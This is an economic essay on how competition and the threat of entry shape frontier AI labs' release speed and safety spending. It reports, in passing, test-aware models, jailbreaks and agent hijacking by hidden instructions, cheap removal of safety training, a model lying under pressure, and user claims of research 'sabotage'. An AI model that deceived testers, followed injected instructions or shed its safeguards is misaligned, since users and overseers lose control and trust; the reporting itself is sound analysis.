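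More teams usually increase the danger. If e = 1, teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every team's capability is public, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, it falls to 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because teams that know they are close cut their precautions further.

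In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that information can also help, because the firms in their model respond to each other over time. Two firms develop a technology, and each eventually decides whether to stop for good. Further progress by the more advanced firm risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm has reason to continue as long as another year's work would raise its profits by a larger percentage than that year's chance of disaster.

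If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop once the danger is high enough, because each knows that its rival will follow. If they find out too slowly, they may race until there is a disaster. Even with perfect information, they take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. But a monopolist continues until the risk to its own profits outweighs the gain, so having no rivals does not make it stop at a point that is safe for everyone else.

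In a second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows firms to pause and restart while safety research catches up. Suppose racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year and safety research can keep up with half that speed. Both firms do better at the safe pace if racing carries a steady risk of disaster above 10% a year. If the risk is high enough for restraint to last, a leader may run some distance ahead of safety research and then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a model, because one can build a large lead before the other responds.

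Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that three racing labs would take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

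These figures are illustrative, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and adjusted the model so that the labs would race at that speed. The more useful result is that most of the gap in risk comes from the contest for commercial leadership, and less from each lab bearing only part of the danger it creates. A lone lab with no possible challengers would face no contest and would bear all of the risk to the industry's profits. In Gan's model it should therefore move at about the slower pace, but a credible entrant would bring the contest back.

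Gan also finds that labs would slow down if they all published their discoveries immediately, because no lab could get ahead. Very fast copying might therefore remove the incentive to race.

### Code red at Google and OpenAI

Google is the closest real example of a dominant company speeding up its AI releases in response to a newcomer. It had announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from the general public. Executives said a large company had more to lose than a start-up if its chatbot gave false answers. The replacement effect may also have contributed, since a chatbot's single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of search results.

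OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January the newspaper reported that Google planned to show more than 20 new AI products that year and had created a faster route through its internal reviews. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, and Bloomberg reported the following month that some staff who had reviewed it thought it was not ready.

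OpenAI had been a visible potential entrant since at least 2020, when it released GPT-3, but Google did not rush to release LaMDA until ChatGPT had become popular. Potential entry therefore seems to have put much less pressure on Google's release schedule than actual entry did.

OpenAI declared its own code red in December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. According to press reports, Altman told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and delay work on advertising, shopping and health. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December. OpenAI said the code red had helped with the release but had not determined its date. This was rivalry between two leading developers, and a company with no close rival might have kept working on advertising.

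### Less time for testing

OpenAI's testing times also seem to have shrunk as competitors caught up. It held GPT-4 back for about seven months, when it had a clear lead. In May 2024 it released GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that the safety team was under pressure to finish its tests in about a week, and that staff received invitations to the launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. By April 2025, according to the Financial Times report mentioned in connection with R1, some testers had only days to test.

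The racing models would predict this trend, but other things changed too. GPT-4 was a bigger advance on its predecessor than GPT-4o was, so it needed more testing, and OpenAI had automated some tests by 2025. But Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now recognise more often when they are being tested, which makes reliable testing harder and short tests less informative.

Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, describes frontier AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* as an existential race for market share that distorts developers' research spending. Even if this is a fair description of the present market, we can infer little from it about a leader whose competitors have not yet entered.

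### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent example of a developer holding back a model ahead of its competitors'. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and that it would not offer the model to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

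| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-February | Mythos finishes training, on SemiAnalysis's assumption |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
| Late April | Britain's AI Security Institute finds GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos Preview in its cyberattack tests |
| Early June | Anthropic releases Fable to the public |

OpenAI matched Mythos on these tests 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, which was a little over two months after Mythos probably finished training. Open-weight models were still months behind in July.

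Anthropic's lead may have made it easier to delay a wider release, but it can't explain the whole delay. Anthropic released Fable nearly seven weeks after GPT-5.5 came out. It could wait partly because it had other strong models to sell, and because the organisations with access to Mythos were also some of its most valuable customers. It was also short of computing power, and Mythos was expensive to run, with a price per token five times that of its Opus models. A company in that position might have limited access even without safety concerns.

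The dates also don't show whether GPT-5.5 made Anthropic release Fable earlier than it otherwise would have. They do show that rivals can put pressure on a leader much sooner than followers can. Anthropic had about two weeks before anyone else offered a model as good at finding flaws, while a dominant developer facing only open-weight followers would have had months.

### Does a leader with a safe margin slow down?

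People who hope for a leader sheltered from entry can point to some theory. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues modelled two firms racing to a discovery in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. Each firm needs a certain number of steps to reach the discovery. In each period, it can take one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost. It learns of its rival's progress only after the period ends.

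When two firms are level, each takes two steps at a time, at least near the end of the race. If one firm is a single step ahead, the other may gamble on catching up. If the lead is two steps, the follower gives up and the leader slows to one step at a time, as a monopolist would. A two-step lead is safe because the follower can gain only one step before the leader finds out and responds.

A leader that slows down can also lose its lead. Gilbert describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a leader relies on the knowledge it has already built up and spends less on research, while followers spend more and catch up. A leader that slowed down for safety would run the same risk.

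There is little direct evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. The first result fits the idea that a leader can be more careful, but the participants didn't have investors or a company to protect.

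Google's restraint with LaMDA, OpenAI's long wait with GPT-4 and some public statements suggest that rivalry is part of what keeps the companies moving quickly. In January 2026, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed. In September, Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk expressed support. These statements are weak evidence of what any of the companies would do as a monopolist, and critics suspected that government limits on speed would mainly protect the incumbents.

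Some evidence from computer processors goes against the idea that the threat of entry makes a leader race on capabilities. Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon estimated in 2011 that Intel would have improved its processors about 4% faster without its rival AMD. Computers last for years, so Intel had to improve its processors enough to persuade people to replace computers they already owned. AI customers pay by the token or the month, so a dominant developer would face less of that pressure. But it might still want better models to attract new customers or speed up its own research.

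A leader also needs to know that its lead is safe. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, the lead has to be larger than the ground a rival can gain before the leader notices. A dominant AI developer could be six months ahead of every rival model on the market and still be behind one that a competitor has not released.

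## Does the threat of entry shrink what a leader can spend on safety?

The threat of entry limits how much a leader can charge, and therefore how much it can spend on safety work that earns it nothing. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how this works.

Suppose the leader can supply a unit of its service for 10, including a normal return for its investors, and an entrant could supply one for 12. Buyers prefer the leader's model and would pay 3 more for it. The entrant can't charge less than 12 for long, so buyers stay with the leader at any price up to 15. The leader can therefore spend up to 5 a unit on unrewarded safety work without inviting entry. Of that 5, 2 comes from its lower costs and 3 from its better model.

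| Entrant's unit cost | Value of the leader's quality lead | Highest price that keeps the entrant out | Most the leader can spend on unrewarded safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 15 | 5 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

If nobody could enter and the leader's most profitable price were 20, the leader could spend up to 10 a unit on safety. The threat of entry cuts that to 5 in the top row and to zero in the bottom row.

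An entrant's sunk costs give the leader more room to spend on safety. If an entrant has to sink 100 before its first sale and expects to sell 50 units, it needs an extra 2 per unit to recover that cost, so the leader's room in the top row rises from 5 to 7. In AI, this would help much more with the leader's newest model than with routine work that open-weight models already do well. The room would also shrink between releases as followers caught up, making it harder to fund a safety team steadily.

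### When buyers, the law or fear of accidents pay for safety

The leader can spend more on safety if buyers value it. If every 1 it spends makes its service worth 0.40 more to them, it can recover 0.40 in its price, and a room of 5 will pay for about 8.3 of safety work. Trout expects competition to produce plenty of work on everyday failures such as invented facts, because a developer that fixes them wins customers. Preventing a rare catastrophe does not reliably win customers.

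Trout's evidence for this difference includes a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the examples of safety research included biased decisions, the same share wanted more priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. The inference is plausible, but a survey of what experts want is weak evidence of what companies spend.

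A law can keep safety spending from putting the leader at a competitive disadvantage by imposing the same cost on every firm. If a rule costs both firms 4 a unit, the leader can charge up to 19 and still has 5 a unit to spend on safety beyond what the rule requires. Buyers pay for the rule through higher prices. If the rule binds only the leader, perhaps because the entrant runs an open-weight model from another country, the leader can still charge no more than 15 and has only 1 a unit left for extra safety spending.

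So far the law requires few safety measures from AI developers. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, but most such measures were voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them compulsory.

A leader may also pay for safety to protect itself. Anthropic, for example, runs a system that checks its AI agents' actions on its own computers before they happen. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. A company that relies on agents for its research would want such a system even if no outsider cared.

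The threat of entry can also weaken a leader's incentive to protect itself, because the leader has less to lose. Suppose a leader expects future profits of 1,000, and a major accident would destroy them. A safeguard that makes such an accident one percentage point less likely is worth 10 to the leader. If the threat of entry cuts expected profits to 300, the safeguard is worth only 3, and the leader no longer has a financial reason to pay 5 for it.

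Banking offers some evidence of this effect. Michael Keeley found in 1990 that American banks with more market power held more capital and had a lower risk of default, and he argued that competition had encouraged risk-taking by making a bank's future less valuable. The effect may be weaker in AI, because banks also had insured deposits, which let them take risks partly at the government's expense.

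Self-protection also gives a company only a limited reason to spend on safety, because it can't lose more than it has. Trout thought in 2025 that a $20 billion liability, roughly the most commercial insurers could cover, would plausibly bankrupt many AI start-ups. Anthropic could now pay that much out of cash. But a catastrophe could do far more than $20 billion of damage, and a profit-seeking developer has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could be made to pay.

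### Why a profit-seeking provider might not cut back

Tsoy, by contrast, finds that the threat of entry lowers a provider's fees but does not change how much it invests in safety. In the model, one provider sells a language model to several competing firms. An extension adds a second provider that could enter. Its offer gives the firms a better alternative, so the first provider has to accept lower fees.

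For example, suppose each of four firms gains 100 from using the provider's model, and bargaining gives the provider half the gain, so it collects 50 from each firm above the cost of serving it. Now suppose an entrant's offer would leave each firm 60 better off than having no model. Only 40 remains to bargain over, so the provider collects 20 from each firm above cost.

If the provider then makes its model safer, so that each firm gains another 10, the fee it charges each firm rises by 5, with or without the entrant. The four firms together pay an extra 20, so in both cases the provider will fund the improvement if it costs less than 20. The entrant reduces the provider's rent without changing its return on further safety work.

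The provider must still earn enough to stay in business. Tsoy considers an entrant that would invest as much in safety as the incumbent does. If the firms pay by subscription, the incumbent's profit is

(mφ − 1) × the incumbent's spending on safety

where m is the number of firms and φ is the provider's share of the bargaining gain. With a share of a quarter and ten firms, it earns one and a half times what it spends on safety. With three firms it would lose money, and it would not offer the model at all. The level of investment is therefore unaffected only in markets with enough customers to share the cost.

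Tsoy's result also holds only if the entrant can't copy the incumbent's safety work. If the entrant in the example could copy the improvement for free, each firm's alternative would also improve by 10, and the incumbent could not raise its fee. This limitation is serious because, as Trout points out, safety research consists largely of ideas, which spread easily. A leader that expected entrants to copy its methods would have less reason to pay to develop them, although copying would make the entrants' models safer.

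The two models give different results because they describe different kinds of safety work. In Tsoy's model, customers pay for improvements, and a provider that cares only about profit invests until the next improvement would cost more than it brings in. In the model with a room of 5, nobody pays the leader for the work. A leader that cared only about profit would spend nothing on it, whether or not anyone could enter, while one that wanted to do the work could spend no more than its rent. Tsoy's result therefore applies to everyday errors but not to catastrophes, because most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers. For catastrophes, the room for unrewarded spending matters more.

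In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one may drive the provider out of the market. A provider that has already had to cut its fees because of potential entrants has less profit to absorb the cost of the standard, so it would presumably leave at a lower standard than a provider protected from entry. Moving existing liability from customers to the provider changes only the fees in the model, because the provider passes the cost back to customers.

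### What developers spend on safety

Developers publish very little about their safety spending. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a way to report how a developer uses its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research computing from 13 to 20 July. IT之家 notes Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure the company's total safety effort.

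The table compares the available figures with revenue. OpenAI's accounts come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on reporting by Ed Zitron that the Financial Times verified. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's estimate of how much compute its new monitoring adds. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, but Mowshowitz reports a profit of 11% of revenue on an adjusted measure that excludes some costs.

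| Company | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Available figure on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.8 billion (third quarter of 2026) | Loss of $0.6 billion; adjusted profit of about $1.8 billion | About 6% of AI research computing in one week of July 2026 |
| OpenAI | $13.1 billion (2025) | Loss of $20.9 billion | Computing overhead of about 20% for new monitoring (August 2026) |
| Alphabet, including Google DeepMind | $350 billion (2024) | Profit of $112 billion | Not reported separately |

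Anthropic's safety computing took roughly 2.5% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, if the 6% share of research computing that safety received during the week in July was typical. The company spent $9.7 billion on research computing in the first half of the year, so 6% comes to about $290 million a quarter. Second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion, judging from the growth rate that Mowshowitz gives. Including staff costs might double safety's share of revenue.

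The threat of entry would be the binding limit on spending of this scale only if the leader had almost no advantage over entrants. In the illustration, 5% of a price of 15 is 0.75, which the leader could easily afford even after losing its quality lead.

More ambitious safety work could reach the limit much sooner. A 20% overhead on the leader's whole unit cost of 10 would add 2 to that cost. This would use up 2 of the 5 units of room, and more than half of the 3.5 that remains when the quality lead halves. Some of that spending would benefit the developer, since monitoring also protects it.

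*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two sources of extra computing for safety research: computing that would otherwise serve customers and computing used for capability research. In one calibration, the probability of a catastrophe is 75% if the lab develops AI at full speed. Taking computing from customers, mostly early on, lowers this to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered it by at most one more percentage point.

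Gan's lab operates under a regulator that limits how much service customers can lose. With entry, a leader would lose more by turning customers away or cutting capability research to free resources for safety. An entrant could serve the customers it turned away and use their payments to help cover its sunk costs, and cutting research would shrink the leader's advantage in quality.

Figures on safety staff are even scarcer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of the company, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16 that year. The count depends on who is included.

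### Rent that goes elsewhere

Even a leader with plenty of rent may not spend it on safety. OpenAI in 2023 is the closest case of a developer with a clear lead. That July it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, which would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team never received close to the promised amount. OpenAI probably had no rents in 2023, but it had billions of dollars from Microsoft and still chose to use the computing power elsewhere.

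OpenAI's accounts for 2025 show that a company can also pay for safety work without earning rents. Its costs of $34 billion were more than two and a half times its revenue, and investors covered the difference. Their money can create slack for a few years, but they expect to earn it back, so a credible threat to future rents should make them less willing to provide it.

Owners who care about safety also have a reason to put money into capabilities first. Suppose the leader in the illustration can keep its quality lead at 3 by spending 1.5 a unit on capability research each year, and that without this spending the lead halves each year. If it funds the research, it can spend 3.5 a unit on safety every year. If it puts everything into safety, it can spend 5 in the first year, 3.5 in the second, 2.75 in the third and about 2.4 in the fourth. After four years, the leader that funded the research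 has spent slightly more on safety in total, 14 against 13.6, and still has its lead.

An obvious weakness of the argument is that more capable models may also need more safety work. Still, the argument helps explain how a company can sincerely value safety and spend most of its research computing on capabilities. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as a plan to have AI build its own successors, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would be willing to give up for safety.

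Anthropic's legal structure gives its leaders unusual freedom to spend on safety. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can generally elect most of the directors. A company that the founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

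That structure should blunt pressure from investors who might think the company slow and too safe, a pressure that Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted. The founders could ignore such complaints for a long time, but they would find it harder to ignore customers leaving for a better model.

According to The State of AI, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told the Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say more broadly that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. These people know the companies well, but they were all describing existing rivals rather than potential entrants.

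Anthropic expects its computing figures to shift if developers coordinate to slow down, but it did not say by how much. If rivalry keeps the safety share at 6%, a leader sheltered from it might spend more on safety.

### How safety policies treat rivals

Several developers' safety policies include provisions about competitors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

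Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a similar exception. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge how high that risk was and press the US government to act.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes the replacement as a set of "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would be no safer if one company paused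 while the others kept moving fast, and presented the change as a renewed commitment to safety.

Critics could reply that the commitment was most useful in that situation, since a company with no close rivals would find it much easier to pause. Kaplan's argument is stronger if the company that pauses would lose its influence to less careful ones. Anthropic repeated the point in June 2026, arguing that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead, according to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*.

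None of this reasoning would excuse a dominant developer that faced only potential entrants. OpenAI's exception applies only once another developer has released a dangerous system. A leader six months ahead of everyone could pause for almost six months before anyone overtook it, if it knew how far behind the others were. On paper, a secure lead would make Anthropic's new policy stricter. Time reported that the policy still promises a delay if the company's leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

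But Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead, and it has already rewritten the policy once under competitive pressure. A dominant developer could do the same when it expected a new entrant. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong. A legal requirement would be harder for a leader to drop as its lead narrowed.

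A developer with close rivals can still show restraint. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026, while Anthropic saw no need to pause its own. OpenAI was then competing with several developers of similar ability, so it was willing to give up some speed without a secure lead.

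## Would entrants be less careful than the leader, or compete on safety?

A careful leader can make only its own models safe. If other companies enter, the public is exposed to their models too, so safety also depends on who enters. A lab whose founders left the leader because they thought it reckless might raise standards, but a company that rents chips to run someone else's open-weight model may have no safety team.

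### Why a newcomer might take more risks

A new company usually has less to lose from an accident. In the earlier illustration, the safeguard that was worth 10 to a leader expecting profits of 1,000 would be worth only 0.5 to a newcomer expecting 50. A newcomer also has fewer users to discover its model's failures, and it starts behind. In the simplified race experiment, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

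xAI's experience suggests that a bad reputation can cost an entrant little. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts. Less than a week later, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic and Google. The department had probably settled the terms beforehand, but the incident did not make it withdraw.

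### How strict standards for the leader help entrants

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models a market in which an incumbent has to meet a stricter safety standard than an entrant. Each company trains a model on a set of examples and chooses what share of them to label with the safest answer rather than the most useful one. A company suffers reputational damage if its model strays too far from the safest answers, and the limit is tighter for the incumbent. Users choose the model that performs best.

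Suppose the incumbent has unlimited data and labels a share α of it for usefulness. Its performance still falls short by (1 − α)²L, where L measures how far apart the most useful and the safest answers are. An entrant with no safety limit can label everything for usefulness, so it falls short only because its data is limited. With N examples, its shortfall is roughly N^(−ν), where ν is about 0.34 for language models. The entrant catches up when

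N^(−ν) = (1 − α)²L

This happens at a finite N, so even unlimited data does not protect the incumbent. If tighter scrutiny leads the incumbent to label 20% of its examples for safety instead of 10%, its shortfall quadruples, and the entrant needs only about a sixtieth as much data as before.

The entrant has no such advantage over an incumbent with little data, because the shortage of data hurts the incumbent's performance more than the safety limit does. The entrant then needs about as many examples as the incumbent has. Over a middle range, when the incumbent's data grows 16-fold, the amount the entrant needs grows only about eightfold. Beyond that range, it stops growing.

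The entrant's advantage shrinks quickly if it faces a similar limit. The entrant needs about eight times as much data each time the performance gap created by the two limits halves, or about 15 times as much once the gap is small.

Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that closer scrutiny of dominant companies could make the market easier to enter but reduce safety, because entrants win users by taking risks that the incumbent can't. A leader that chose to be more careful than the public demanded would make entry easier in the same way.

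The result depends on the assumption that safety makes a model less useful, whereas Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never does. Each assumption holds for some kinds of safety. Refusing dangerous requests makes a model less useful to some customers, but inventing fewer facts makes it more useful to nearly all of them.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also leave open whether the entrant would survive. If it succeeded, it would presumably attract the same scrutiny that had held back the incumbent. It would also still have to pay for chips and experiments, even if it saved on data.

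### The kinds of safety that buyers can judge

Entrants may instead compete on safety if customers will pay for it. That depends on whether customers bear the harm and whether they can tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

| Kind of safety | Who would suffer the harm | Can a buyer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable answers | The buyer | Yes, through testing and use |
| Protection of the buyer's data | The buyer and its customers | Partly, through contracts and audits |
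| Resistance to hijacking | Mainly the buyer | Partly, through specialist tests |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Mainly other people | Yes, but refusals may look like a fault |
| Prevention of a catastrophe | Everyone | No |

Hijacking here means hiding instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that it acts against its user.

The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni pointed out in 1973 that buyers can't judge some qualities even after using a product. A driver may never learn whether a car needed the repair a mechanic recommended. Catastrophic risk is similar, because a customer could use a model for years without learning that it had a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

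Customers may leave because of precautions that protect others. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) describes users who complained that Claude was undermining their machine-learning research. One of them built a tool to send such work to other companies' models. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degraded answers about AI research while the model was in use, but said that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. Such limits give the customer a worse research assistant, though they may benefit others if they slow the spread of AI that can build better AI.

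Anthropic has nevertheless done well with business customers. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimated that Anthropic's share of corporate spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. Reliability probably helped, but Menlo credited much of the growth to Claude's coding ability. The growth is therefore weak evidence that customers were paying for safety.

Companies can also advertise the kinds of safety that customers can't check. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute accuses Anthropic of marketing itself with a "veneer of safety" while focusing on possible future catastrophes and neglecting everyday errors and misuse.

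Safe Superintelligence relies even more heavily on trust. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. They said its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. It has raised billions of dollars with nothing to sell, so it has had to persuade investors and researchers, rather than customers, with its promise of safety. Outsiders can't tell how careful it is, because it keeps its research secret.

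### How new and established developers compare

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June. The table adds the year each company began. The scores, out of 4, come from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Developer | Founded | Score | Safety framework |
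|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 (C+) | Published, with weakened commitments to pause |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 (C) | Published, but leaders can overrule the safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 (C) | Published, but unclear about who can halt a release |
| Meta | 2004 | Fourth place | Published, but without an auditing mechanism |
| Z.ai | 2019 | Fifth or sixth place | None published |
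| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | Fifth or sixth place | None published |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 (F) | Published, but effectively non-binding |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 (F) | None published |
| Mistral | 2023 | Last place (F) | No full framework |

The three companies with failing grades are the three youngest, which fits the idea that entrants are less careful. But Anthropic, the next youngest, came first. The experts also gave credit for governance and published policies, which a new company may not have had time to develop. eWeek cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

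A published framework may not require much either. xAI's August 2025 framework allowed it to release a model that lied in just under half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework, but the experts found none two years later. They thought Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative.

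The Future of Life Institute publishes the grades to put reputational pressure on companies whose incentives may favour profit over safety. The grades can help buyers see differences they would otherwise miss, but they don't give buyers a reason to pay to protect other people.

### Tests of Chinese models, and weights that nobody can recall

Tests of the models themselves also suggest that some followers take fewer precautions. In September 2025 CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models. Agents running on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from a user's task. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

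CAISI is part of a government that wants to limit DeepSeek's influence, but anyone can download the models and repeat the tests. These results may also be out of date, and CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 reported only on capability and cost.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small, poorly protected systems. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the test did not compare the companies' safeguards.

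The institutes published their findings on 23 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights a few days later. A company that keeps its weights private can correct a fault, block a user or withdraw the model, but Moonshot can't do any of this with copies that others have downloaded. Stronger safeguards might not have helped for long, because users can train them away. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

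Open weights therefore limit what a careful leader can achieve by holding a model back. If an entrant publishes a comparable model six months later, the delay has given others six months to prepare, but the leader can't keep the capability from attackers any longer. Established companies such as Meta and OpenAI have also published weights, so they can cause the same problem.

### Anthropic's path from entrant to leader

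Anthropic is the best example of a safety-minded entrant that succeeded. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. It finished an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but released it only in March 2023, after ChatGPT. That month the company wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

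Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and established developers then adopted similar policies. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to start "a race to the top" and to make developers compete on safety. Governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain why other developers adopted them.

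The Future of Life Institute found that the same developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all later weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases because of what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that governments had not yet established a lasting alternative.

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They included the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as well as campaigners for a pause and people who want faster development. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organisers' three charges:

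- Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

Some of the signatories have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open-weight models. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI.

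The second charge is plainly true, regardless of who makes it. The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged a leaked Anthropic draft bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that the Anthropic draft was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

A company can have the best safety practices in its industry and still not be safe. David Krueger, for example, signed the statement and also sat on the panel that ranked Anthropic first. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). The danger depends on how powerful a company's models are as well as how careful it is, so a careful leader may be more dangerous than a careless follower.

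Anthropic's leaders deny that success has changed their priorities. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes Amodei promising on the day of the listing that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. He said it would not give in to business or political pressure.

NPR reports that the company's employees hold an estimated $232 billion of shares, which will make that promise harder to keep. The founders and shareholders could also dissolve the trust that appoints most of the directors, though all seven founders would have to agree.

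In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, another signatory, questioned the defence that a company may build dangerous AI if it is safer than its competitors. He argued that such a company has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make racing seem necessary.

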